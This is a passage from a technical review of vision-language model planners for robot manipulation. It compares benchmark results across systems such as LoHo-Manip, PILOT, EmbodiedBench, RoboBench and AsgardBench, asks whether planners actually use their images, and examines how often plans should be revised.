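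Other planners mark the image instead of relying on words alone. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents LoHo-Manip, whose planner outputs a list of finished steps, a list of remaining steps, and a path for the gripper. The software draws this path on the camera image, and the controller learns to follow it. The planner receives only the newest image and its own previous list of finished steps. If the gripper fails to pick up a mug, the next image still shows it on the counter, so "pick up the mug" should stay on the list of remaining steps without a separate failure detector. The training data included made-up failures in which the gripper appeared to hold the wrong object and the correct next step was to drop it.

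*Grounded Action Model* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the planner, a VLM called Molmo2, point at the target object. The planner therefore doesn't need a phrase that distinguishes one of three identical cups from the others. The controller locates the chosen object in three dimensions and ignores most of the rest of the scene. Molmo2 also keeps earlier images, which it needs for tasks such as putting objects back where they were.

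*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested nine VLMs as planners for one controller, π0.5. It used LIBERO-PRO, which alters standard simulated tasks by moving the objects or changing the target. The next table compares results with and without a planner.

| Test | Measure | Controller alone | With a VLM planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, real two-armed robots | Task progress | Up to 44% | Often near 80% |
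| *Addressing the Orchestration Gap*, LIBERO-PRO | Success | 12.8% | 44.3% to 53.3% |
| LoHo-Manip above π0.5, VLABench simulator | Average score | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| LoHo-Manip above StarVLA, VLABench simulator | Average score | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Grounded Action Model against π0.5, real arm | Steps completed | 42.4% | 64.7% |

The system with a planner did better in every row, but only the LIBERO-PRO row keeps everything else the same. In Google DeepMind's test, some tasks required a web search, which the controller could not do alone. LoHo-Manip's controllers had extra training to follow the drawn path. In the last row, the two systems had different controllers, and the new controller accounts for at least some of the gain. In a separate test without a planner, the new controller and π0.5 each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts in familiar surroundings. When the researchers changed the scene's appearance,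 the new controller succeeded in 17 and π0.5 in 4.

Another possible explanation for the LIBERO-PRO results is that the planner was making up for π0.5's tendency to repeat movements it memorised in training. Zhang and colleagues ran their controller, the Grounded Action Model, on the same benchmark without a planner. In the six settings with moved objects or new targets, π0.5 scored the same in both papers, so the two tests are comparable. Averaged over those settings, the Grounded Action Model succeeded 47% of the time, about as often as π0.5 with a VLM planner. A controller that locates its target properly needs less help from a planner, at least on short tasks.

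How much the choice of VLM matters depends on the task. On LIBERO-PRO, the best and worst of the nine planners were only nine points apart, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did no better than the general Gemini 3.5 Flash. But in Ahmed and colleagues' sorting test, plan success ranged from 21% to 100%. The gap between planners was also large in Google DeepMind's tasks, which involved memory, web searches and up to nine steps.

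### Slow planners and weak controllers

A large VLM takes time to respond. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) compared a single model that both plans and acts with a two-level system that called Gemini 2.5 Pro at fixed intervals. The paper suggests that the delay left the controller following outdated commands, which led it into situations unlike its training data. LoHo-Manip spends less time on planning by calling its planner once every 100 controller steps. On a real robot, the planner can run about twice a second and the controller about ten times a second. Using a small planner, with 4 billion parameters, trained for one job also helps.

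A good plan also doesn't help much if the controller can't carry it out. On *RoboCerebra* (2025), a benchmark of long simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 16% of attempts with GPT-4o as planner, and in about one percentage point fewer when GPT-4o got no images. Using the benchmark's own correct plans instead raised success by just over nine points, so roughly three quarters of attempts still failed.

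### Pictures in place of sentences

*Dream What I Can*, published in October 2026, uses a video model to generate a short series of subgoal images from the current image and the instruction. These images can show where on the shelf a mug should go and how the gripper should hold it, which the instruction "Put the mug in the cupboard" does not specify.

To train it, the researchers had to decide which frames of a demonstration video make good subgoals. A frame a moment later is easy to reach but achieves little, while the final frame may be too far away to guide the controller. They scored each possible series of frames $s_{t_1}, \ldots, s_{t_K}$ by

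$$w_g\,U(s_{t_K}) \;+\; w_r \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log R(s_{t_{k-1}}, s_{t_k}) \;-\; w_s \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Omega_k$$

and kept the series with the highest score. $U$ measures progress on the task at the last chosen frame. $R$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the robot can get from one frame to the next quickly and reliably, judging by the recorded videos. $\Omega_k$ penalises uneven spacing, and the weights $w$ balance the terms. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so one hard transition lowers the score of the whole series, as in Text2Motion.

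Because $R$ does not simply fall with time, the method can skip mistakes. In one recording, a person controlling the robot picked up a nut, dropped it almost immediately and picked it up again about 100 frames later. The learned $R$ between the two grasps was 0.80 because the nut was back in nearly the same position. A score based only on elapsed time would have been 0.004.

The researchers then gave the same small controller different kinds of plan. In Push-T, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Each real task had 20 attempts, so a 5% success rate means one success.

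| Plan | Push-T | LIBERO-Long | Fold a box (real) | Pack a box (real) | Line up cubes (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 79.2% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Sentences | 62% | 75.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Complete video | 70% | 84.0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 72% | 82.4% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Selected frames | 86% | 91.2% | 40% | 65% | 55% |

Plans written as sentences helped little on Push-T and slightly hurt performance on LIBERO-Long. An instruction such as "push the T from left to right" does not include where to touch the block, which is most of the difficulty. Success on LIBERO-Long fell to 78.0% when frames were selected without the reachability term and to 74.2% without the progress term, so badly chosen frames can be worse than no plan.

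These tasks depend on precise positions, which is where a picture helps most. For the mug, a sentence is probably enough for most steps, and a picture would mainly help with placing it on a crowded shelf.

### Finding movements that match a picture

*Dream What I Can* trains a controller to follow pictures. Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026), in *PILOT*, also from October, instead search for suitable movements while the robot works. A video model generates a clip of the task, and the software takes six evenly spaced frames as subgoals. A world model, which predicts the result of a movement, then compares candidate movements. If $\hat{z}_{t+h}$ is the predicted scene after $h$ movements and $z_{g_k}$ is the subgoal picture, both as lists of image features, the software looks for the movements that minimise

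$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+h} - z_{g_k} \rVert^2$$

The search starts from movements proposed by π0, tries many variations, and repeatedly narrows them down to the best ones. The robot makes one movement, takes a new image, and searches again.

The intermediate pictures are necessary because the world model predicts only a few movements ahead. If the planner has only a picture of the finished task, reaching for a cup can make the scene look less like the goal, because the arm moves before the cup does. The search then avoids movements the task requires.

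Liu, Cui and Desingh tested four pick-and-place tasks on a real arm, with ten demonstrations and 20 attempts per task, and also ran the ten long simulated tasks in LIBERO-10.

| Method | Real arm | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Search towards a picture of the finished task | 0% | 0% |
| π0 alone | 13.8% | 38% |
| Search towards generated subgoals, without π0 | 55.0% | 22% |
| PILOT (generated subgoals and π0) | 68.8% | 60% |
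| PILOT with frames from an expert's run as subgoals | not tested | 88% |

On the real arm, the generated pictures produced most of the gain, and π0 was a useful starting point even though it usually failed by itself. In LIBERO-10, the pictures alone did worse than π0 alone, and only the combination worked well. In the last row, replacing the generated pictures with real ones raised success by 28 points, so flaws in the generated pictures caused at least that many of the failures.

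### Errors in generated pictures

*Dream What I Can* counted a generated plan as successful only if its last picture showed the right arrangement and no block vanished, split, appeared from nowhere or jumped implausibly. These errors matter because a controller that follows a picture with a missing block has no correct state to aim for. Complete videos often failed the test because the model has to generate a long video in pieces, each continuing from the last, and small errors build up until objects deform or disappear. Shorter series of selected frames did better, passing in 86% of attempts at lining up blocks, compared with 71% for complete videos, but they passed in only 52% when the blocks had to form a standard shape.

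A generated picture can also look perfect but show something the robot can't do. For example, a video model can show the robot holding the wide mug even if the mug doesn't fit in its gripper. PILOT's world model might predict that no movement achieves this subgoal, but the robot would still carry out the best movement it found, because the system has no step for giving up on a subgoal.

PILOT's fixed schedule is another weakness. It generates all its pictures at the start and moves on to the next after two rounds of search, whether or not the scene matches the current one. Its planner is therefore open-loop by the definition used for sentence plans, even though PILOT chooses each movement from a fresh image. If the mug slipped, the later pictures would still show it in the gripper. Liu, Cui and Desingh acknowledge that the fixed schedule makes it harder to recover from a failed grasp. *Dream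 What I Can* generates new pictures from the latest image during the task, which takes about a second each time.

Other planners combine sentences and pictures. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EVLP*, trained a model to write the next step and generate a picture of its result. On simulated block and letter tasks, it succeeded about 79% of the time, compared with 47% for the best sentence-only planner and 49% for the best picture-only planner. The planners also differed in design and training, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to combining sentences and pictures.

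Their experiments also show that standard measures of image quality are a poor guide to whether a picture is useful as a plan. When they added a training reward for pictures in which the objects moved as they would in reality, success in a simulated desk-arranging task rose from 62.2% to 67.6%, while the standard score for similarity to the correct picture stayed at 0.95.

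## Whether planners use the images they are given

A planner that receives camera images can still write its plan almost entirely from the instruction. On RoboCerebra, GPT-4o's success rate was only about one point lower when it got no images. ViLa beat planners that relied on detectors by a wide margin, but that comparison changed the language model as well as the input. A more direct test is to run the same planner on the same tasks with and without images, changing nothing else.

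### What removing the image measures

Let $c$ stand for everything else the planner receives, such as the list of skills, the record of earlier steps and any text feedback. If $S$ is the success rate with a given set of inputs, the test measures

$$\Delta = S(I, c, o) - S(I, c)$$

where $I$ is the instruction and $o$ the images. A large $\Delta$ means that the planner got something from the images that it could not get from $c$. A $\Delta$ near zero has two possible explanations. The planner may be ignoring its images, or it may be using them well but finding only what the text already contains. If $c$ includes the sentence "the cupboard is shut", even a perfect planner gains nothing from a picture of the shut door. In terms of the ceiling on success without perception, the text has already raised the ceiling.

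Swapping the image for one from another scene would distinguish between the two explanations. A planner that ignores its images would do as well as before, while one that relies on them would plan for the wrong scene. Chakraborty and colleagues made this kind of swap with written object lists, but most tests with images only remove the images.

### EmbodiedBench

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, ran the test on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. In EB-ALFRED, the model plans household tasks, such as putting washed lettuce in the fridge, and in EB-Habitat it moves objects around a home. Both use high-level skills like those in the mug example. In EB-Navigation, the model moves the robot towards an object in small steps and turns, and in EB-Manipulation it outputs positions and angles for the gripper. Most systems leave the model's work in the last two environments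 to a controller.

| Environment | Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Without images, GPT-4o completed five more tasks in EB-ALFRED and nine fewer in EB-Habitat, but differences that small could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without images in every environment except navigation. Both models relied heavily on images for navigation. On the 60 tasks where the target was out of sight at the start, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 55% to zero without images.

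Each of the two household environments has six subsets of 50 tasks. In EB-Habitat, GPT-4o's average success rate fell three points without images, and the whole fall came from the long-horizon subset, where the robot has to move several objects. GPT-4o completed 32 of those tasks (64%) with images and 18 (36%) without. Its average across the other five subsets rose from 58% to 60% without images.

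A gap of 14 tasks in 50 would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but this is the largest of twelve such comparisons for GPT-4o, and the most similar comparisons show no gap. GPT-4o scored 54% on the long EB-ALFRED tasks with or without images, and GPT-4o-mini scored 14% both ways on the long EB-Habitat tasks.

If the effect is real, the way the robot searches in EB-Habitat may explain it. The robot can travel to pieces of furniture but not directly to an object, so it has to visit places until it finds what it needs. With a camera, the planner can tell from one image whether the wrench is on the table. Without one, it has to try to pick up the wrench and read the error message. This is manageable for one object, but a run ends after 30 steps or more than ten invalid actions, and a search for three objects could reach either limit.

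### What the text supplied instead

In EB-ALFRED, the "find" skill always takes the robot to the requested object if it exists in the scene. The planner therefore doesn't need to locate objects, and the skill doesn't need a camera because the simulator already has every object's position.

The list of actions also contains information about the scene. EB-ALFRED offers between 171 and 298 numbered actions. The first 162 are the same in every home, and the rest cover extra copies of objects in the current home, such as a third mug or a tenth cabinet. So the planner can tell from the list alone that there are several cabinets to try.

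Even in tasks designed to test vision, the answer can be easy to guess from such a list. One subset of EB-Habitat describes objects by their appearance, such as a "small red object with green top" that belongs on a large gray piece of furniture with a backrest. The listed skills include picking up a strawberry and placing things on a sofa, so a language model can work out the answer. GPT-4o completed 74% of the tasks in this subset without images and 68% with them.

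When an action is impossible, the simulator may also give the planner the reason, for example that the robot is already holding something. Yang and colleagues removed this feedback on the 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks. Success fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and 8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about five and four tasks. The images did not make up for the missing text. Worked examples in the prompt mattered more than either the feedback or the images. Without the usual ten examples, success fell from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude to about 40% for both.

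These aids would let a planner without images succeed in the shut-cupboard scene. It would try to put the mug away, read that the cupboard is closed and open the door. The simulated robot can open doors while holding an object; in one worked example, it picks up a piece of apple, opens the microwave and puts the apple in. Discovering the closed door late therefore adds a step or two, while a real one-armed robot would first have to put the mug down.

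The flat household scores show that images add little when a simulator has already done most of the perception. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a planner needs a camera in a real home, where no simulator supplies a mug's position or the reason a step failed.

### Few perception errors

Yang and colleagues also sorted 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs by cause, ten from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation.

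| Cause of failure | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as a missing step or an impossible action | 55% | 44% |
| Reasoning, such as stopping too early | 41% | 23% |
| Perception, such as misidentifying an object | 4% | 33% |

The 4% figure for perception errors is compatible with GPT-4o having good vision, but also with it ignoring its images when it plans. The planner writes a description of the image before it plans, and a perception error is a mistake in that description. If it described a shut door correctly and then planned as if the door were open, the failure would count under planning or reasoning. Comparing runs with and without images is better evidence of whether the planner uses them.

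The higher figure for manipulation fits the design of those tasks. The prompt lists each object's coordinates but labels the objects only "object 1", "object 2" and so on. The same numbers appear in the image, so the model needs the image to tell which object is the star and which is the container. If the version without images kept the coordinates, it could still guess among a handful of objects, which may be how it succeeded in 16% of tasks.

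### Questions that need the picture

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Its benchmark has 1,200 questions about video clips and still images, many of them filmed from a first-person viewpoint. Half are four-option multiple-choice questions about whether an action can start and what it will change. The other half ask for written answers about the order of steps or recovering from a failure. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores the written answers against a detailed rubric.

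For the control without vision, the researchers removed the clips, the images and any text derived from them. They tested two general models and their own Causal Planner, an 8-billion-parameter VLM they had trained on a million examples of similar questions.

| Model | Multiple choice, full input | Multiple choice, no vision | Written answers, full input | Written answers, no vision | Overall, full input | Overall, no vision |
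|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Planner | 46.7 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 19.8 | 45.28 | 22.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 16.8 | 38.18 | 19.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.8 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 16.5 | 36.99 | 20.07 |

Without vision, overall scores fell by about half, and every model did about as well on the multiple-choice questions as random guessing, which would score 25. General knowledge alone did not let the models eliminate the wrong options, so they evidently used the visual input.

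This control removes more information than the one in EmbodiedBench, where GPT-4o lost its images but kept the simulator's text. These models lost both the images and the text about the scene, so the result measures how much all the information about the scene helps. It doesn't show that an image is better than an accurate description. The questions are also about particular clips, such as what changed after an action, whereas a model can write a sensible plan for "put the mug in the cupboard" without seeing the kitchen.

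A model can depend heavily on images and still use them poorly. With the full input, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 13 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, while human experts scored 86.97 overall. Lu and colleagues tested reasoning about recorded events, and no robot carried out any of the answers.

### RoboBench: the same model with and without images

Both patterns appear in *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,092 questions based largely on recordings of real robots. The researchers have since added models from 2026 and run one of them, GPT-5.4, with and without images.

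| Question type | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as where an object is | 56.2 | 27.1 |
| Affordances, such as where to grasp | 46.4 | 25.6 |
| Diagnosing a failure | 46.2 | 22.3 |
| Deciding whether a step is finished (single-arm robots) | 67.9 | 52.9 |
| Choosing the next step (single-arm robots) | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| Writing a whole plan from an implicit request | 50.8 | 38.5 |
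| Writing a whole plan from an explicit request | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Writing a whole plan, average of the main planning set | 70.9 | 73.7 |

Without images, GPT-5.4 scored near chance on the multiple-choice questions in the first three rows. It also scored near chance on whether a step was finished, a yes-or-no question that a success detector would have to answer. But it wrote complete plans about as well without images as with them.

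The wording of the request explains part of this. An explicit request names the object and where it should go, so the steps follow from the words. An implicit one, such as "I'm thirsty", could mean water, juice or tea, so the planner has to know what is on the table. Removing the images lowered scores by 12 points on implicit requests and had no effect on explicit ones.

The scoring explains some of the rest. Half of a plan's score is the share of steps in a reference plan that it reproduces, with the right skill, object and details. For the other half, a VLM works through the plan from the first image and counts how many of the required changes, such as an open drawer, the plan would bring about. A generic plan does well on both halves if most scenes with the same request have the same solution. People who received the images scored 54.5 on the main planning set, 19 points below GPT-5.4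 without images. They presumably understood the tasks, so the score must partly depend on writing steps in the same form as the reference.

The average also hides small gains from images. GPT-5.4 scored higher with them in eight of the ten planning categories, though never by more than about six points. It scored much lower with them in one category, objects with particular physical attributes (64.8 with images and 80.4 without).

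The text-only run shows that questions about perception, affordances and failure diagnosis require grounding in the scene. Luo and colleagues say it confirms this for their questions in general, but on whole plans it scored higher than 15 of the 18 models that received images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them at perception.

### One instruction, several right plans

Testing whether a planner adapts to a scene requires tasks in which the same instruction calls for different plans in different scenes. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), built at Microsoft Research, has 108 such tasks. It uses AI2-THOR, the simulator behind EB-ALFRED, and keeps a "find" action that brings the chosen object into view.

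In one task, the robot must drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start clean or dirty, and empty or full of coffee. If the mug is dirty, the robot has to wash it before using the coffee machine, and if the sink is full of other things, it has to clear the sink first. After each action, the planner receives new images and is told only whether the action succeeded. Like ViLa, it writes a complete plan each time, and the robot carries out the first step.

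Images more than doubled the success rate of all but the weakest models. The researchers also tried giving the planners detailed reasons for failed actions, as EmbodiedBench does, and they still succeeded far less often without images. So explanations of failures can't be the only reason that GPT-4o managed without images in EB-ALFRED. The variation between scenes matters too. A dirty plate probably doesn't make any action fail, so the planner would never get an error message about it, but the task still ends with toast on a dirty plate.

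A planner without images could try to avoid the problem by washing every dish as a precaution, much as the six-step plan included opening a cupboard that might already be open. But a step limit leaves little room for this. A run ends after 20 steps or twice the length of a known solution, whichever is greater, and sometimes earlier if the planner is making no progress.

AsgardBench still handles much of the perception for the planner. The simulator positions the robot correctly for each action and picks a drawer or cabinet large enough for the object, so the wide-mug problem can't occur. The benchmark tests whether a planner detects the state of an object in front of the robot, such as a dirty mug, and changes its plan.

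### Hiding part of the image, or adding more

Removing the image completely can't distinguish a question that needs one glance from a question that depends on fine detail. The ZTE NebulaBrain Team (2025), in *EmbodiedBrain*, used a graded version of the test. They covered a random share $\lambda$ of an image's pixels, from none to 90% in steps of ten points, and put the same question to the model ten times at each level with different pixels covered. If $P(\lambda)$ is the share of correct answers, the question's threshold is

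$$\lambda^* = \min\{\lambda : P(\lambda) < 0.1\}$$

When a question has a low threshold, the model can no longer answer it once a small part of the image is covered. A question that the model still answers with 90% of the pixels covered requires almost no information from the image. The team reasoned that a model learns little about vision from questions it can answer from text alone, so they used the method to select training examples.

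The same method could grade the questions in a planning benchmark, but the cut-off of 0.1 would need changing. A model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time, so its accuracy might never fall below 0.1 even if it depended completely on the image. Covering random pixels also hides large objects poorly. A cupboard door may be recognisable from a small share of its pixels, while the gap that shows it is ajar may not be.

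Adding images can also hurt performance. In EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the two previous camera images as well as the current one, and success fell, particularly in manipulation. Adding a second camera angle lowered success too, especially for GPT-4o. The models seemed to treat earlier images as the present state. In the slipping-mug scene, a model could then plan from the image in which the gripper still holds the mug.

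*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more deliberately whether newer models use their images. For questions about where objects are relative to each other, it supplied one useful view, then added two or four misleading ones. The extra views interfered with the models' answers. This test is closer to an image swap than most are, because a model that ignored its images would not be affected.

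### Scores of models from 2026

These benchmarks were run on different models, so few direct comparisons are possible. In the table, the RoboBench column covers whole plans, and the other two cover all the questions in their benchmarks. A dash means the benchmark's results do not include that model.

| Model | Lu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | – | – |
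| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | – | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 70.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.2 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 51.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 79.3 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | – | 75.0 |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 70.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in all three columns, scored one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the first column but 19 points lower in the third. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of scores on the others.

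Plan-Bench has 699 questions and does not test execution. It scores spatial understanding separately from planning, and the best models at one were not always the best at the other. Kimi K3 had the highest score for spatial understanding, at 69.5, but scored only 63.5 on multi-step planning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.4 on spatial understanding and 73.0 on multi-step planning. Either planning takes abilities beyond understanding the scene, or some of the planning questions can be answered without much attention to the picture.

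Feng and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which scores 6.5 if guesses at open-ended questions are always assumed to be wrong. This is a very weak baseline for planning questions, because GPT-5.4 scored 73.7 on RoboBench's whole plans from text alone. Running the same 28 models on Plan-Bench without images would show how much of each planning score depends on the images.

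## Iterative refinement: revising the plan, and how often

Refinement means changing a plan after the planner has written it. A system can revise the next step, the whole plan, or the program that moves the arm. It can do so before the robot acts, after a step fails, or at fixed intervals.

Inner Monologue revises the next step after a text report, and DoReMi revises it when a constraint no longer holds. Both make changes only after something has gone wrong. Another approach is to check the plan for faults before the robot moves.

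### A critic that never receives the instruction

*Integrating LMM Planners and 3D Skill Policies for Generalizable Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes LMM-3DP, a system for a one-armed kitchen robot. GPT-4V writes a plan from the camera image and updates it after every skill. A critic then uses the image and the plan to check whether the next step makes sense in the scene. If it doesn't, the planner uses the critic's reasons to write a new plan.

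The critic does not receive the person's instruction, because the instruction tends to bias the planner. For example, a planner told to close all the drawers might include one that was already shut. The table compares the full system with a version that planned once and had no critic. Each figure comes from ten attempts.

| Difficulty | Task | One plan, no critic | Replanning and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
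| Random errors in the arm's movements | Turn on the tap | 40% | 80% |
| | Close a drawer | 40% | 70% |
| The scene changes during the task | Put all the fruit in the sink | 0% | 60% |
| | Close both drawers | 0% | 50% |
| The instruction does not fit the scene | Pick up a pan that isn't there | 10% | 100% |
| | Open a drawer that is already open | 50% | 90% |

The comparison removes the critic and the replanning together, but the design of the tests suggests which one helped. In the last two rows, success meant answering "done" without moving. The robot had taken no step that replanning could respond to, so the critic probably accounts for the gain. In the middle rows, a person changed the scene after the robot's first action, so a single plan was bound to fail, much as in ViLa's open-loop tests.

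The critic checks only the next step, so, like SayCan's affordance scores, it would flag the shut cupboard only when the robot was already holding the object. But it would also give the planner the reason. The critic isn't given the instruction, so it can't assess whether a feasible step helps carry it out.

A critic can also review a plan several times. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), one language model criticised sequences of household actions and another revised them, for up to five rounds. The sequences came from people, so the test measures how well the models find errors, and no robot carried out the revised sequences. After one round, 62% of the sequences needed no further changes, rising to 89% after two rounds and 96.5% after three.

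A sequence that has stopped changing may still contain mistakes. The best critics missed about one error in ten, and neither model received an image that could have revealed more errors. The critics also removed necessary steps, such as picking up a plate a second time while setting a table.

Weaker planners may gain more from criticism. In *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly* (2025), VLMs criticised and revised their own plans for simulated block tasks. Success improved by 26% for a model with 12 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 27 billion.

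### Predicting the result as a picture

A critic that receives only the current image must infer the consequences of a step. *Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner a predicted image of those consequences. Its simulated robot fits interlocking pieces into a board, and most boards can be assembled only in certain orders. The planner, a 13-billion-parameter VLM, receives images of the current scene, $o_t$, and the finished board, $o_g$.

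The planner proposes a step, and a separate image model $T$ generates a picture of the scene after it. The planner then proposes the next step from that picture, and so on for $H$ steps. With hats for things that have not happened, and $\hat{o}_t = o_t$ at the start,

$$\hat{l}_{t+k} = \pi_{\text{propose}}(o_g, \hat{o}_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+k+1} = T(\hat{o}_{t+k}, \hat{l}_{t+k})$$

The planner finally receives the last picture together with its own proposals and chooses the step that the robot will carry out:

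$$l_t = \pi_{\text{reflect}}(o_g,\, o_t,\, \hat{o}_{t+H},\, \hat{l}_t, \ldots, \hat{l}_{t+H-1})$$

In one run, it first proposed picking up a purple brick. The predicted picture showed little progress, so it chose a yellow one instead.

To teach the planner to do this, the researchers let it act in the simulator and recorded what an expert program would have done at each moment. For the reflection examples, they used the real image from $H$ steps later instead of a predicted one. The table gives the results on 100 unfamiliar boards.

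| Version | Success | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations only | 47.8% | not reported |
| Further training, no reflection | 77.8% | not reported |
| Reflection in training only | 82.2% | 0.45 |
| Reflection in training and use, generated pictures | 82.4% | 11.10 |
| Reflection in training and use, simulator's pictures | 85.4% | 6.05 |

The further training added 30 points, and the reflection examples added another 4.4. Reflecting while the robot worked added only 0.2 points with generated pictures and took about 25 times as long. With perfect pictures from the simulator, it added 3.2 points. Feng, Han and colleagues argue that the extra boards solved with reflection are the hard ones, where the robot has to remove pieces it has already placed. They may be right, but nearly all of the benefit remained when the planner skipped the pictures. The results with generated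 pictures also benefited from a few test examples in the image model's training data.

They also tried a tree search, which explores many sequences and scores them. It took 391 seconds per step. It also lowered the demonstration-trained planner's success rate from 47.8% to 24.0%, because it sometimes replaced a valid plan with a worse one.

Eze and Crick (2026) tested prediction on a real robot arm in *Verify2Act*. GPT-4o proposes three plans for arranging blocks, and a model predicts the result of each as a list of image features, which takes much less time than generating a picture. A trained critic then scores the predicted scenes. Across 60 attempts, the robot succeeded 83.3% of the time with this system and 53.3% when it ran GPT-4o's first plan. With generated pictures, as in *Reflective Planning*, it succeeded 46.7% of the time.

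Better plans explain only a small part of that 30-point gain. GPT-4o's first plan was already right in 93% of attempts, so correcting the others could add at most about seven points. The rest of the gain came from skills working more often, although every version used the same skills. Some correct plans may be easier to carry out than others, but the experiment can't separate this from luck.

The quality of the prediction also matters. With an older prediction model, the critic never approved 38% of the plans, and the robot ran them anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones, so the critic's approval did not help identify which plans would succeed.

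Prediction helped much more in a simulated task of assembling nuts in clutter, where the first plan usually failed, raising success from 17% to 58%. On the real arm, it increased the time for each planning call from 3.4 to 24 seconds.

### Every two steps, or only after a failure

Revising a plan during the task requires choosing how long the control horizon should be. Wang and colleagues varied its length while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

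The experiments used four environments. In CUBE-EASY, an arm puts coloured boxes in a basket, and YCB-EASY replaces the boxes with household objects. In YCB-MEDIUM, fruit goes on a plate and everything else in the basket. In YCB-HARD, the robot gathers ingredients for a fruit salad for someone who dislikes sour fruit. Rules limit the order of placement. For example, the red box must go in before the grey one. The robot has two skills, pick and place, and the planner must supply coordinates for every placement.

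Three VLMs planned from 50 random starting arrangements in each environment. They received images, but the prompt also listed every object's position. Nothing moved unless the robot moved it, because Wang and colleagues expected that changing scenes would automatically favour frequent replanning. The experiment therefore measures how well replanning corrects the planner's own mistakes and failed placements.

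The open-loop planner wrote one plan. The others started from the same plan and replanned after any failed step. With the full horizon, this gave them one more chance. With the half horizon, they also replanned halfway through, and with the short horizon, they also replanned after every two steps. The table shows how often the robot placed every object and obeyed every rule. The last column shows results for the short horizon without the previous plan in the prompt.

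| Environment and model | Open loop | Full horizon | Half horizon | Every two steps | Every two steps, no previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE-EASY, GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| CUBE-EASY, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 34% | 54% | 78% | 18% |
| CUBE-EASY, Llama 4 Maverick | 71% | 80% | 66% | 31% | 0% |
| YCB-EASY, GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 65% | 69% | 89% | 81% |
| YCB-EASY, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 72% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
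| YCB-EASY, Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 18% | 24% | 37% | 13% |
| YCB-MEDIUM, GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 9% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| YCB-MEDIUM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| YCB-MEDIUM, Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 46% | 50% | 59% | 0% |
| YCB-HARD, GPT-4.1-mini | 4% | 9% | 11% | 14% | 0% |
| YCB-HARD, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 26% | 64% | 74% | 60% |
| YCB-HARD, Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
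| Average | 25% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 32% |

Even in these static scenes, one chance to replan after a failure raised the share of trials in which every object reached its place, regardless of order, in all 12 rows and by an average of 22 percentage points. It did not reduce ordering mistakes, because breaking an ordering rule does not make a step fail and so does not trigger replanning.

The effect of the horizon is less clear. Replanning every two steps beat the other two horizons in ten of the 12 rows, but only two of those leads were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the control horizon makes little difference as long as the planner also receives its previous plan. However, their average success rates rise steadily with more frequent replanning, and 50 trials are too few to establish a 15-point gap when success is near 50%. Planners that replanned more often were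 also allowed more VLM calls, so the trend may reflect extra attempts at a failed placement as much as fresher plans.

Revising the plan more often did the clearest harm to Llama 4 Maverick on CUBE-EASY, where success fell from 80% to 66% and then to 31% as the horizon shortened. The order of the boxes was still right about as often as before, but the share of trials with every box in the basket fell from 96% to 33%, so the new plans probably replaced good coordinates with bad ones.

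### Reusing the previous plan

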